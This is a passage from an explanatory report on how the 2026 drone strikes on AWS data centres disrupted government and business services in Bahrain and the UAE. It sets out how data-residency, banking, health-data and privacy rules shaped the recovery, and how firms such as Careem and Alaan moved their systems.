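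Neither notice named a provider. Gulf Daily News, a Bahraini newspaper, reported the trouble alongside Amazon's worldwide outage of that week, which is the most likely cause. The dates do not match exactly, because Amazon's service had returned to normal on Monday 20 October. Some Bahraini systems may have taken days longer to recover, or the iGA may have been slow to comment.

Amazon's 2025 outage began in Virginia. A Bahraini system that failed with it either ran abroad or ran in Bahrain and relied on something abroad, such as a service that checks passwords. If it ran in Bahrain, even a strict residency rule would not have prevented the failure, because such a rule controls where data is stored but still lets the system depend on services abroad. It is unclear which explanation applies, or whether the iGA changed anything afterwards.

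### What the law said about data abroad

TeleGeography's general statement that local government agencies work under strict residency rules is hard to confirm for Bahrain. Al Mutawah and Maxwell described the Cloud First Policy in terms of how ministries should obtain computing. They wrote that AWS's local region "enabled" Bahraini organizations to store and process data in the country, which sounds more like an option the government valued than a requirement. This is thin evidence, because a promotional post is not a reliable source on legal duties. Contracts or security rules may also have set tighter limits on particular systems, such as police records.

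The rules are clearer for personal data. Bahrain's general privacy law is Law No. 30 of 2018, and GCC LexAI's *Bahrain AI Governance & Digital Strategy*, part of an index of Gulf legislation, lists Order No. 42 of 2022 on transferring personal data abroad. Broadly, the law allows transfers to countries that the data-protection authority has listed as protecting personal data adequately. Transfers elsewhere require the authority's permission or an exception, such as the consent of the person concerned.

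A ministry that chose a listed country needed no new permission, at least under the privacy law, and could have started copying data on 2 March. For an unlisted country, it would have needed the authority's approval, since a labour ministry could hardly have collected consent from thousands of jobseekers while its website was down.

Another Bahraini law from 2018 lets foreign states apply their own law to data they store in Bahrain. The iGA announced that Bermuda had been granted this right in *Granting Bermuda Data Sovereignty over its Data in Bahrain's Cloud Computing Centers* (2026), a month before the strikes. The law does not cover the Bahraini government's own files.

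### Three weeks without full service

On 1 March, the day of the first strike in the UAE, the Information & eGovernment Authority (2026) reminded residents that they could deal with identity cards, addresses, births and deaths online, citing their safety. This was sensible advice during a week of missile attacks, but it also made people more dependent on the government's computers. The next day, one of AWS's three zones in Bahrain lost power.

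Nothing suggests that the damage of 2 March took down the government's main services. *iGA Chief Executive* (2026) reports that the iGA's chief executive, Mohammed Ali Al Qaed, toured an identity-card center on 19 March and promised continuity and a rapid response to "any emergencies or technical challenges". AWS had already been encouraging customers in Bahrain for more than two weeks to copy critical data to another region, but Al Qaed did not mention whether the government had done so.

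The region failed again on 23 March. The next day, AFP's journalists in Bahrain could not reach the government's portal for online procedures or several other services. The country's main telecommunications company apologized for a "technical problem", but AFP did not link it to AWS. Amazon told AFP that it was helping affected customers move to its servers elsewhere.

The disruption at the labour ministry is the best documented. The ministry normally pays unemployment benefits on the 26th of each month. Around that date, it announced on Instagram that a malfunction had affected its online services. Lexis' *News developments* (2026) summarizes a Bahraini press report of 31 March in which Mohammed Al Olaiwi, a member of parliament, urged the ministry to fix the fault and pay on time. Gulf Daily News' *MPs hope system fault will be fixed quickly*, apparently from the same day, reported that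 payments "remained stalled". About 17,000 Bahrainis were registered for the allowances, which start at 150 dinars (about $400) a month for people without a degree.

Al Olaiwi and four colleagues asked the ministry to confirm who was entitled to money without relying on its computers, and to send the payments directly to people's bank accounts. The ministry had promised that claimants would keep their rights, but people with rent due at the start of the month also needed the money on time. No public record shows when the March payments arrived.

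Gulf Daily News attributed the website failures to an Iranian drone attack on "a company facility" the previous Tuesday, which would be 24 March, a day after the first errors in Kong's log. The newspaper may have misdated the attack by a day, or there may have been a second attack. The labour ministry attributed the failures to a technical fault, and the iGA said only that its teams were working to restore all systems.

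Several services may have failed together because they shared an online identity system. The biometric identity project that ran on AWS is part of eKey, the system Bahrainis use to prove their identity online. If such a system fails, people cannot log in to a ministry's services even when the ministry's own servers are working. However, no official has reported that eKey failed, and the services' own dependence on the damaged AWS region would explain the simultaneous failures just as well.

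More damage followed on 1 April, while the government was still repairing its services. *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026), from India's public broadcaster News On AIR, reported that Iran had struck an AWS facility that day and that Bahrain's interior ministry had confirmed a fire there. AWS never posted about the event, so the ministry's confirmation is the most official evidence of it.

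The labour ministry then announced that all its online services were working again. The Daily Tribune's *Labour Ministry* reported that the ministry would automatically reschedule appointments missed during the disruption. PowerUp, a local site, carried the same announcement in *Labour Ministry Systems Back Online* (2026), dated 14 April, about nineteen days after the ministry first admitted the fault.

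On 15 April the iGA published *iGA Continues providing more than 900 Services via the National Portal* (2026). It listed services in health care, education, electricity, passports and employment, and reminded residents that they could also visit its offices or book a video call. The iGA wrote that it "continues" to provide these services, but did not mention the weeks when the portal was unreachable at least part of the time. The figure of 900 does not show how far services had recovered, because the iGA gave no count for the days before the outage. The totals in the AWS post evidently use different definitions.

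Some services may never have stopped. On 20 April The Daily Tribune quoted the education minister, Mohammed bin Mubarak Juma, as saying that remote learning had continued without disruption. If Juma meant the learning platform that Al Mutawah and Maxwell had described, it either ran outside the damaged region or had a working copy elsewhere. The same issue reported the clearest official statement linking the attacks to the outages. Mohammed Al Sisi Al Buainain, secretary general of the elected chamber of parliament, told a conference in Istanbul that attacks linked to Iran had disrupted electronic services. But the newspaper also quoted Al Buainain as calling them "cyberattacks", so it is uncertain whether the remarks were about drones.

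### Where the restored systems ran

The iGA has not published an account of moving its systems. Amazon's whole Bahrain region was unavailable by the end of April, so any government service that had depended on it and still worked in May must have been running somewhere else, either abroad or on other machines in Bahrain.

The most likely destination is another AWS region. Amazon was offering to help with that move, and a system built from Amazon's components is easier to rebuild on AWS than on a competitor's cloud. The labour ministry took nineteen days to recover, which suggests it had no standby ready, since a prepared failover takes hours or at most a few days. That time would fit a rebuild from backups, though finding a copy of the data or waiting for legal clearance could have taken some of it.

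The government may instead have used machines in Bahrain. If 85 percent of its workload was in the cloud, up to 15 percent was still on its own machines, which perhaps had spare capacity. It had also arranged for a locally operated cloud. MEA Tech Watch's *Beyon Solutions and iGA Partner to Launch Bahrain's First Sovereign HyperCloud* (2025) reported that the iGA and Beyon Solutions, a Bahraini technology company, had agreed to build one with Oracle's software. They signed the agreement at the beginning of November 2025, less than five months before the outage, and there is no sign that the service was ready by March.

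It is also unknown whether any ministry lost records for good. Cabral (2026), in *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out*, reported that AWS said in September it could not restore the region. This matters most to customers with no copy of their data elsewhere.

### What the central bank required of banks

Bahrain's banking rules used to be stricter. A 2017 version of the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Outsourcing of Functions Containing Customer Information* (2016) required a bank to get the central bank's written approval before outsourcing work that involved customer information, even to another company in its own group. The rule explicitly included cloud services, so a bank needed approval to rent servers for such work, whether in Bahrain or abroad.

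The CBB reconsidered this in two steps. In July 2021 it asked banks to comment on a separate chapter about cloud services, with control guidelines attached (*Proposed Section on Cloud Outsourcing Arrangements*, 2021). Nine months later it wrote to every firm it licenses, proposing to replace the outsourcing rules in all volumes of its rulebook (*CBB Consultation on Outsourcing Requirements*, 2022). The text that followed, *Outsourcing Requirements* (2022), is only a few pages long and still requires approval for most outsourcing to outside firms abroad, but it excludes "cloud data services" in a bracket.

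| What the bank wanted to do | What the 2022 text requires |
|---|---|
| Rent a cloud provider's machines, in Bahrain or abroad | Notice to the CBB within five working days of signing |
| Use the machines of its own head office or group, in Bahrain or abroad | The same notice, if the service itself needs no license |
| Hire another kind of outside firm in Bahrain | The same notice, if the service itself needs no license |
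| Hire another kind of outside firm abroad | The CBB's approval, requested at least 30 days ahead |

The same wording is in paragraph *GR-9.1.7* (2022) of the rulebook, which the CBB amended in July 2022. The CBB's consultation letter covered all volumes, so the rule presumably binds banks as well as smaller firms.

Bahrain's rules differ considerably from the UAE's. A Bahraini bank that read AWS's advice on 3 March and signed a contract that day with a cloud provider in Germany could have started copying its data at once, and would have had until 10 March to tell the CBB. A bank that already had a contract with AWS and only switched to another AWS region may not have had to send a new notice, because the rule requires notice when a bank signs an agreement and does not address a change of region. A cautious bank would have informed the CBB anyway.

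AWS's *Bahrain*, a page for customers in finance, tells them to get written approval before any new material outsourcing and to ask at least six weeks ahead. The page is probably out of date, because the paragraph it cites from the bank rules on outsourcing does not match the 2022 text. A bank that relied on it in March 2026 could have believed it had to wait six weeks for something the CBB already allowed.

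The CBB attached conditions to this freedom. A bank's contract with its provider must cover confidentiality and encryption, and must give the CBB and the bank's auditors unrestricted access to all relevant information the provider holds. The CBB can therefore inspect records held abroad, provided the contract works as written and the foreign country's law does not block access. The privacy law's limits on transfers also apply.

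The rules are much less specific about backups. The 2022 text requires written policies on business continuity and contingency planning, but it does not prescribe how often a bank must copy its data, how quickly it must recover or where it should keep the copies. According to its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the CBB issued a circular in July 2025 ordering every licensed firm to adopt the national cybersecurity center's measures in full, including "periodic backups of critical systems". A bank could apparently meet that requirement with a nightly copy in a neighboring availability zone. The CBB let banks keep a copy abroad, but it is unclear whether it ever required one.

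Many banks in Bahrain could also use their own group's machines abroad. The same report counts 83 banks at the end of 2025, at least 49 of them branches, mostly of foreign institutions. Under the 2022 rules, a branch may use its group's machines abroad and notify the CBB afterwards. The CBB may also treat the head office's cloud contract as an arrangement within the group if the head office accepts responsibility in writing, including for compensating customers. The six conventional retail banks incorporated in Bahrain had no foreign head office, but the cloud exception was open to them too.

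### What the central bank published during the war

On 11 March the CBB issued a statement, *Bahrain's Banking and Financial Sector Continues to Operate Normally* (2026). The CBB said that banks were serving customers efficiently with "strong safety and redundancy measures in place", that payment systems were working, and that it had been coordinating closely with banks and insurers since the situation began. The rest of the statement was mostly about capital, liquidity and security. It did not mention AWS, cloud services or where banks kept their data.

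The CBB's statement may well have been correct when it was made, nine days after the first damage to AWS in Bahrain. Two of the three zones were sound that day, and no published report identifies a Bahraini bank that had lost its services by then. But the region failed again twelve days later, and the statement is not evidence of how banks fared after that. The public record does not show how many banks in Bahrain used the region, or whether any of them moved workloads abroad.

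The *Financial Stability Report* does not help here either, although it is dated March 2026. It mainly covers the financial system up to the end of December 2025, and its executive summary does not mention the war. The CBB's statement in the report that its payment system "remained robust" refers to the second half of 2025. The report appears twice a year, so the following issue would be the natural place to describe the outage.

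The outsourcing rules may have produced better information, though not quickly. A licensed firm must tell its CBB supervisor if a material problem with a provider remains unresolved after three months. For a bank that first noticed the trouble on 23 March, the three months ended on 23 June. The CBB said it was already in close contact with banks, so it probably knew of any problems much sooner, but it has not published what the banks told it.

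### Whether Bahrain changed its rules

Neither the CBB nor the government is known to have changed, suspended or waived any rule about where data may be kept. Semafor found on 10 March that only the UAE had loosened its rules, but banks in Bahrain needed no relief from the CBB to follow AWS's advice, because the CBB had dropped its requirement of prior approval for cloud services four years earlier.

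The evidence for later months is weaker. The CBB has issued public circulars in earlier emergencies. Its *Ad-hoc Communications* include "Services Continuity Measures", dated 24 March 2020, early in the pandemic. No similar circular about the 2026 strikes is known, nor is any government order relaxing the privacy law's limits on transfers. Private permissions remain possible. A ministry that moved its files abroad in April, for example, may have had an unpublished instruction from the cabinet, or may not have needed one.

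The government stayed with Amazon. Gulf Daily News' *iGA signs strategic deal with Computer World* (2026) reported on 20 October 2026 that the iGA had renewed its agreement with Computer World, which was still AWS's approved partner for Bahrain's public sector. AWS's Bahrain region was still out of service at the time. Unless Amazon installs new equipment in the country, whatever the government buys under that agreement will run on machines abroad.

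## UAE government bodies, health providers and free-zone firms

The central bank's rules and temporary certificates applied only to institutions it licenses. A ministry, a hospital and an investment firm could rent servers in the same AWS data center as a bank, and each would answer to a different authority about storing data abroad. The applicable rule depended on who owned the data, what it was about and where the firm was licensed.

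| Data | Rule on storage abroad | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai government data | Cloud providers must keep it in the UAE | Outright ban |
| Federal government data | Each body judges the risk, but buys from registered cloud services | Closest to prior approval |
| Abu Dhabi government data classed as "Restricted" | Any use of a public cloud needs the emirate's approval | Prior approval |
| Patient records | Must stay in the UAE except in listed cases | Ban with exceptions |
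| Personal data held by most other companies | May leave on any of several grounds | Condition on transfers |
| Personal data held by firms in the financial free zones | May leave on any of several grounds | Condition on transfers |

### Government bodies

The federal security rules do not plainly forbid storage abroad. The Information Assurance Regulation of the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA) sets mandatory minimum security controls for all government bodies and any organization the TDRA identifies as critical, for example in energy or health. Goud, a technology lawyer, wrote in a June 2022 survey of the UAE's cloud rules that these controls do not expressly prevent the use of cloud services. Each organization they cover must set its own requirements for data in the cloud according to the risk.

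The National Cloud Security Policy adds duties about data location. Pinsent Masons' *Security policy supports shift to cloud in the UAE* says the policy is mandatory for government bodies, critical infrastructure and cloud providers, and only guidance for other customers. A customer must know where its data is "at all stages", make sure that its provider operates in "acceptable legal jurisdiction(s)", and be able to reach its backups if an incident locks it out of its main systems. The official summary, the UAE Cyber Security Council's *National Cloud Security Policy*, describes the location rules for customers as a matter of awareness and mentions no ban on storage abroad. This is decent evidence that the policy allows storage abroad, but not proof, because a summary can omit a restriction and the word "acceptable" could imply one.

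Federal bodies face a tighter limit when they buy cloud services. According to Protiviti's *Cloud Security in the UAE* (2026), they can use only infrastructure services registered by the TDRA, and the conditions for registration include data residency and sovereign control. An official willing to accept the risk of using a server in Germany might therefore have found no registered service there. Federal bodies had a domestic alternative in the cloud that the TDRA runs for them on FedNet, a government network that SAMENA Council's *SAMENA Trends* (2022) described as built to meet growing demand for computing and storage. It is unknown whether that cloud had room for a ministry's systems in March 2026.

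Dubai's rule is stricter. The Dubai Electronic Security Center (DESC) restricts cloud providers from storing Dubai government data outside the UAE, according to Goud, who mentions no exception. Government and semi-government bodies must also make sure that any cloud provider they use meets DESC's security standard. AWS's customer page, *DESC CSP Security Standard*, lists only the UAE region as covered by the company's certification. For a Dubai department, AWS was therefore an approved supplier in the UAE but not in Frankfurt. DESC could hardly have certified Frankfurt in a few days, because the process relies on accredited auditors, who in Microsoft's case physically inspected the data centers.

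A Dubai department could still switch from AWS to another provider in the UAE. Microsoft's *UAE DESC CSP Security Standard* describes two certified regions, in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, which let a customer fail over between them without sending data abroad. Oracle has regions in the same two cities and has also passed DESC's audit. Iran claimed to have targeted Microsoft's facilities too, but Microsoft denied any hits or outages.

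TeleGeography overlooks these other clouds when it concludes that customers under residency rules "simply had to suffer" the downtime. A department with a usable backup could lawfully have rebuilt its system on one of them, though that would have taken time and left the data within range of the same drones.

Under Abu Dhabi's own standards, government information classed as "Restricted" should be kept on the emirate's own infrastructure. Goud notes that the standards do not define the term. A government body that wants to put such information on a public cloud must present a business case to the Abu Dhabi Digital Authority and get its approval. A large amount of other Abu Dhabi government data had moved to the cloud. In late 2025 Hessa Al Nahdi, who leads digital transformation at the Abu Dhabi Heritage Authority, told Protiviti that the authority ran entirely on cloud infrastructure.

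### Firms that work for the government

Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, wrote that private companies bidding for government contracts in the Gulf must also host their data locally to be eligible. The examples included defense contractors, accounting firms, logistics companies and IT suppliers. Abuwasel did not cite a particular law, and the requirement probably varies between tenders.

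Dubai has at least one general rule behind this requirement. The emirate's Information Security Regulation covers consultants and contractors as well as government staff, according to menews.ae's *Dubai Electronic Security Center, part of Digital Dubai, to launch Information Security*. Elsewhere, the requirement can pass down through contracts. The government body makes local hosting a condition of the tender, and the winning bidder promises it in the contract, then has to get the same promise from its subcontractors and cloud provider.

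An accounting firm that audits a Dubai government department might keep its working papers on AWS. Even if the privacy law that governs the firm allowed it to move the papers to Ireland, its contract would require the department's agreement, which the department might have no power to give. If the firm kept the department's papers in the same system as those of its private clients, it would have to separate them before moving anything. If it moved the department's papers without agreement, the main risk would be losing the contract and hurting its chances in the next tender, rather than a fine.

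### Patient records

Health records have the most explicit residency rule in the UAE. Article 13 of Federal Law No. 2 of 2019 forbids storing, processing, generating or transferring health information outside the country if it relates to services provided in the UAE. The UAE government's official English text, *Federal Law No. (2) of 2019* (2019), sets a fine of 500,000 to 700,000 dirhams (about $136,000 to $191,000) for violations. The law also applies in the free zones.

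The law also requires providers to keep health records for at least 25 years after a patient's last procedure. The implementing regulations, printed in the Abu Dhabi Department of Health's *Encyclopedia of Health Legislation* (2023), require providers to keep a retrievable backup, update it regularly and test retrieval periodically. They do not specify where the backup should be, but keeping a backup is a form of storage, so Article 13 confines it to the UAE. A hospital that ran its live system in one of AWS's UAE zones and kept its backup in another could have met the backup and location requirements and still lost access to both copies on 2 March.

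Article 13 lets a health authority make exceptions by decision, in coordination with the health ministry. The official English text could cover a decision about a single hospital, while the Abu Dhabi translation ("in the cases defined by decision") seems to refer more to a list of situations. The Arabic text prevails. Under either reading, the authorities could have created an emergency exception in March 2026 without amending the law.

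The ministry had already issued one set of exceptions, Decision 51 of 2021, which took effect on 16 May 2021 according to Al Tamimi's *Health data transfers outside the UAE*. Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates* lists ten permitted circumstances, including reports on the safety of medicines, scientific research, insurance claims and data from wearable devices. Most carry further conditions. In these examples, someone abroad needs to use the data, such as an insurer or a research partner. None of the circumstances named here covers a hospital making an emergency copy of its own records so that it can still access them if its local systems fail.

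The decision's fallback is the formal consent of the patient or the patient's representative. Baker McKenzie noted in 2021 that there was no guidance on the form this consent should take. A clinic with a suitable clause in its registration forms might have been able to argue that every patient had agreed. Without such a clause, a clinic, like the banks, could not collect so many consents during an outage.

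Abu Dhabi's rules are stricter than the federal law. Baker McKenzie (2022) reported that in June 2022 the emirate's Department of Health urged licensed facilities to stop using cloud services for health data, even services hosted inside the UAE. The department's *Abu Dhabi Healthcare Information and Cyber Security Standard* (2024) now allows cloud services but requires the systems to be physically in the UAE, "including backup and disaster recovery". That clause applies to hospitals, treatment and diagnostic centers, insurers and technology suppliers. A separate clause applies to every provider, however small, and forbids copies of health information abroad in any form, even encrypted or anonymized.

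The same standard limits who can help with a recovery, because a provider may not let anyone outside the UAE give remote support for health data in its cloud. An Abu Dhabi hospital with a database specialist in Bangalore would have needed an exemption before the specialist could log in, even to repair a system that had stayed in the UAE.

A provider can ask for an exemption from the ban on foreign copies. Its own management must approve the request before the Department of Health decides. The department designed these exemptions to bring data into the UAE. Officials explained them at a May 2025 webinar, which the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Department of Health- Abu Dhabi Clarifies Cross-Border Health Data Laws* summarizes. An exemption lasts up to a year, and the department renews it if the company has made progress in moving its data and technology to the UAE, where all of it must eventually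 be. A hospital with a damaged data center would have been asking to move its data out of the country instead. The department could have granted that request anyway, but the summary mentions neither an emergency procedure nor a deadline for the department's answer.

Abu Dhabi's earlier opposition to the cloud may have limited the damage. A hospital that followed the 2022 circular would have kept its records on its own machines until the new standard took effect in August 2024, and may not have moved them since. The department used both cloud services and its own machines. Its head of information security, Eissa Naser Al Hammadi, told Protiviti before the war that it chose this approach partly for geopolitical reasons.

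### Ordinary companies and the financial free zones

Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, which took effect on 2 January 2022, is the main law on customer and employee data for most UAE companies, which are not banks or hospitals and do no work for the state. The law does not apply to government data, or to health and banking data that have their own legislation.

Under the decree-law, personal data can go to any country whose protection the UAE Data Office, the federal privacy regulator, considers adequate. Goud lists three other grounds: the person expressly consents, the transfer is needed to perform a contract with that person, or a contract imposes the law's safeguards. A furniture shop could copy its customer list to Frankfurt if it met one of these conditions. The decree-law does not restrict the shop's stock records, because they are not personal data.

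Companies probably did not have to comply with the decree-law by March 2026. It gives them six months from the publication of its implementing regulations, which were still pending in June 2022. The government is not known to have published them before the strikes. If it had not, the six months had not begun, and the shop ran little risk under this law by following Amazon's advice. A cautious company might still have hesitated without an official list of countries with adequate data protection. The Law Reporters, a legal news site, warns that a company can have transfer problems even if it uses a UAE cloud region, because its backups or support staff may be elsewhere.

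The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) are financial districts with their own commercial laws, courts and regulators. Each has a data protection law, the DIFC's from 2020 and ADGM's from 2021, and the federal decree-law does not apply to their firms. Both laws follow the European model. A firm can send personal data without seeking approval to any place on its zone's list of adequate jurisdictions, which includes the European Union countries. For other destinations it needs a safeguard, usually standard clauses in its contract with the recipient, unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies.

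The DIFC's law defines a third country as any jurisdiction outside the DIFC, including the rest of the UAE and even the surrounding emirate of Dubai. A DIFC firm that kept client files in AWS's UAE region, which is outside the zone, had therefore already exported them under that law. Moving them to Germany would send them to a country that the DIFC had formally recognized as safe.

Financial firms in the zones also answer to a supervisor, which is the Dubai Financial Services Authority in the DIFC and the Financial Services Regulatory Authority in ADGM. Together with the central bank, these supervisors have issued guidelines on cloud computing and other new technologies. According to Goud, a firm may need its supervisor's approval before it carries out a material cloud project. A free-zone firm could therefore be allowed to export its data under the privacy law but still have to wait for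 permission to use the new system.

### A clinic and an asset manager on 2 March

Two hypothetical AWS customers, an outpatient clinic in Abu Dhabi and an asset manager in the DIFC with private clients, each run their live system in one of the two impaired zones. It is the afternoon of Monday 2 March, and AWS is recommending a move to Europe.

The clinic has a nightly backup in the other impaired zone. It cannot lawfully set up a replacement in Frankfurt, even with every file encrypted, unless the Department of Health grants an exemption. It can request one and keep notes on paper while it waits. If it finds a readable copy of its records somewhere in the UAE, it can load that copy onto Microsoft's or Oracle's machines in the country, though it must first check the new provider's security and may need to deal with the department about using a new cloud. Its doctors may be able to look up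 some patients through Malaffi, the exchange that connects health providers in Abu Dhabi, if Malaffi is still working. The clinic could not solve the problem by handing it to the company that supplies its records software, because that company would be under the same ban.

The asset manager has kept a second copy of its data in Ireland since it opened, as its data law allows, so it can start restoring its systems there the same afternoon. It should call its supervisor, because its original approval may not cover running everything from Ireland. If one of its clients is a government fund whose contract requires local storage, that client's files may have to stay in the UAE.

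The asset manager's legal freedom would have helped it much less if it had never made the copy in Ireland, because it might not have been able to read its files while AWS's storage service was failing. The two customers differed mainly in what they could do before the war. The law let the asset manager prepare for the loss of the whole region, while the clinic would have needed an exemption to do the same.

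### What is known of their response

No public account shows a UAE ministry, a Dubai government department or a hospital moving data abroad after the strikes, or being refused permission to do so. TeleGeography and Abuwasel reasoned from the rules and named no such customer. Protiviti's interviews with security officials were published in July 2026 but took place between August and December 2025, so they don't cover the response.

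One recorded purchase came after the strikes, in May 2026, when two UAE companies, Core42 and Solutions+, agreed to supply sovereign cloud services to public-sector bodies and to the companies of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor. Informa Connect's *Data sovereignty in the Middle East* (2026) reports the agreement without linking it to the strikes, and sovereign cloud projects were common in the Gulf before the war.

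There is likewise no known waiver or amendment from the authorities responsible for government data, health records or the free zones. The official summary of the federal cloud policy, dated 18 June 2026, mentions no wartime exception. Abu Dhabi's health standard is not due for revision until May 2027. As with the banks, the authorities could still have given permission privately. Abu Dhabi's Department of Health accepts exemption applications by email on a standard form, so it could have let a hospital copy its records to Europe without a public announcement.

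## Companies and software suppliers that moved their systems

An ordinary UAE company had about as much legal freedom to move its data abroad as the asset manager in the Dubai financial district, though it may not have prepared as well. Some AWS customers were back online within two days of the second zone's failure. Others spent a week moving their systems by hand, or waited almost two weeks for AWS to recover. How quickly a company recovered depended mostly on where it had kept copies of its data and which of Amazon's tools still worked, and little on the law.

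### The steps of a move

A company leaving a failed region needs a readable copy of its data. If it has a recent backup in another region, it can restore from that. Otherwise it must extract the data through whatever services still work in the failed region. Cyber Security News counted 109 affected services in the UAE region at the worst point, 25 of them fully disrupted. S3, Amazon's storage service, was one of the 25, so companies could get errors when they requested their files.

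Companies usually delete old backups automatically to save money, so a firm that keeps seven daily backups and cannot make new ones has none left after a week. AWS suspended some of these deletions, according to a notice that Securiti reproduced on 4 March. From 8 March, MongoDB suggested that customers keep their UAE backups longer.

The choice of region depends on distance as well as law. Light in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and Frankfurt is about 4,800 kilometers from Dubai, so a request and its answer take at least 48 milliseconds. One such delay is too short to notice, but a program may send its database 30 requests, one after another, to build a single page. If the program moves to Frankfurt and the database stays in Dubai, the page takes almost a second and a half longer, so a company usually has to move both together.

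The company then rents machines in the new region and rebuilds its networks. If it keeps a machine-readable description of its whole setup, software can recreate most of it in hours. Otherwise, engineers must reconstruct years of settings from old notes. They also need the programs, which many companies store as ready-made packages in Amazon's container registry. The Mainstream (2026) listed the registry among the affected services, along with the management console, the website where customers control their machines. Moving also changes the company's network addresses, and a business partner that accepts connections only from known addresses will refuse connections from the new ones until its list is updated.

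Databases are harder to move than ordinary files because they keep changing while they are being copied. A MongoDB database keeps several copies on different machines and accepts changes only while a majority of them work. If a customer has one copy in each of the three UAE zones and two zones fail, the database stops accepting changes. On 2 March MongoDB suggested adding copies in another region. Two more would give the customer a working majority of three out of five. But each new copy contains the whole database, so adding one counts as an export under a residency rule.

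Most companies encrypt stored data, and an encrypted copy is useless without its key. AWS normally ties a key to one region, so a customer that hasn't set up the key in both regions needs the damaged region's key service to unlock the data. The Mainstream listed that service as degraded, along with Cognito, which many apps use to sign in users. Fraud.net, a company that checks transactions for fraud, attributed its clients' login failures to Cognito in its incident log, *UAE* (2026).

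Once the new system works, the company must redirect its users. Phones and browsers look up a service's address in DNS, the internet's directory of names, and store the answer for a set time. If that time is a day, some will keep trying to reach the dead data center for up to a day after the change. In Network World's *AWS Middle East outage* (2026), Brad Lassiter, who runs an IT services company, advised AWS customers to shorten the storage time. This works best before a failure, because a phone that has already stored the old address keeps it until the original time runs out.

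The last step is to account for what happened between the latest backup and the failure. If a shop last backed up its data at 16:00 and its machines fail at 16:30, the card network may have half an hour of payments that the shop has no record of. Staff must trace them through bank statements, emails and customers' complaints. Lassiter recommended checking high-value transactions by hand.

AWS sells tools that automate much of this work, but the strikes had impaired several of them too. *When “Multi-Region Strategy” Means “Outrunning a Military Conflict”* describes how a software consultant spent about a week moving a customer's platform from Bahrain to Europe by hand because every automated migration tool was broken. The platform served millions of users in seven countries. This is one person's account and partly humorous, but it is consistent with AWS's own notices.

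### A hypothetical: 40 terabytes

Suppose a company has 40 terabytes of data in the UAE and a 10-gigabit-per-second link to Frankfurt. Forty terabytes is 320,000 gigabits, so the copy takes 32,000 seconds, or just under nine hours, at full speed. At half speed it takes almost 18 hours. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second link running at full speed, it takes nearly four days.

Data recorded during the copying adds little to the transfer time. If the company records 2 terabytes a day, about 0.7 terabytes of new data will have arrived by the end of the first pass. Copying it in a second pass takes ten minutes, and a third pass to copy what arrived during the second takes about eleven seconds.

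The calculation assumes that every request to the source succeeds. If only one request in five succeeds and the failures are random, the company needs an average of five tries per file. Neither retrying nor a faster link will retrieve a file from a machine that has lost power.

Three firms with 40 terabytes each could therefore have had very different experiences from the afternoon of 2 March:

| Firm | Wait for permission | Copying | Loading, testing and redirecting | Back online after |
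|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing copy and machines in Frankfurt | None | None | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Readable copy in the UAE, but needs permission to export it | 8 days | 9 hours | 12 hours | Almost 9 days |
| Only copy in the damaged zone | None | Impossible | Impossible | Unknown |

The times for permission, loading and testing are assumptions. The eight days for permission is the time between the second zone's failure and the first dated press report of the central bank's permissions. The second firm can rent and prepare empty machines in Frankfurt while it waits, because this exports no data, but waiting for permission still accounts for about 90% of its delay. Its readable copy could also fail during the wait.

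The third firm would not benefit from a fast link or a helpful regulator. If it kept its data only in the first UAE zone that AWS lost, it would have learned in September that AWS could not restore the data, as InfoQ reported. Its best hope was to recreate the data from records kept elsewhere.

### Careem, Alaan and Hubpay

The business news publisher EnterpriseAM restored its website on 4 March after moving to another AWS region and recovering missing data by hand from its local systems. It reported the same day that the ride and delivery platform Careem, the food-delivery company Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay were running again. It wrote that services were recovering as they moved to AWS facilities in Europe, the United States and Asia, but did not say which companies moved where.

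Careem had a large system to move. According to Dynatrace, which supplies its monitoring software, Careem runs entirely on AWS and has more than 800 microservices, small programs that each do part of the work. Before Careem adopted Dynatrace's software, its engineers analyzed 40 terabytes of raw logs a day, as much data as the hypothetical firm stores in total.

Careem said its services were fully operational by Tuesday 3 March, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. Two months later, Tech Newsday reported that Careem had moved to other AWS regions overnight. But EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs*, citing CNBC, listed Careem among the services that reported outages on 3 March, so the recovery may have finished during the day.

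Careem does not appear to have published its own account of the move. If the report of an overnight move is right, the company must have prepared, because engineers cannot rebuild 800 programs and their connections by hand in one night. It probably had a machine-readable description of its systems, and recent copies of its most important data outside the UAE. It may also have moved only the main services overnight and the rest later.

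Alaan, which provides payment cards for companies, told customers in a notice that its web and mobile apps were down and that they could not submit receipts, even by WhatsApp or email. Card payments still worked, and customers could still add money to their accounts, so the system that approved payments probably ran outside the damaged zones, perhaps at a partner company. Someone would later have to match receipts to the payments made during the outage.

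For Hubpay, the public evidence is little more than press reports that it went down and was back by 4 March.

It is unclear how strictly the residency rules bound these three companies. Careem's ride and delivery records would ordinarily come under the federal decree-law on personal data, which probably did not bind companies yet. A payment firm falls under the central bank's storage rule or the looser free-zone rules, depending on who licenses it. Careem's app also handles payments, so the central bank's rule may have covered part of its data.

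None of the three has said publicly which data it moved or whether it consulted a regulator. Alaan and Hubpay's quick return is not evidence that they broke a rule, because they may have moved only their programs and left customer records in the UAE zone that still worked, or they may have had permission to move everything.

### Snowflake, MongoDB and the suppliers that waited

Many companies used AWS only because a software supplier ran its product there, and they depended on that supplier to move it.

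At 14:07 UTC on 1 March, Snowflake, whose service stores and analyzes companies' data, began advising customers with replication (a regularly updated copy in another location) to switch to that copy, according to its *AWS* (2026). This was about an hour and forty minutes after the trouble began and almost sixteen hours before AWS posted its first notice of the failures that spread to a second UAE zone. Snowflake repeated the advice in every notice through the evening of 2 March, but customers without replication could only wait.

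Red Hat, which sells a platform for running other programs, was slower to change its advice. Its *AWS Outage* (2026) shows that at 13:37 UTC on 2 March it was still telling customers to use another zone in the UAE, although it knew that two of the three zones there had lost power. About four hours later it recommended restoring from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", repeating AWS's phrase.

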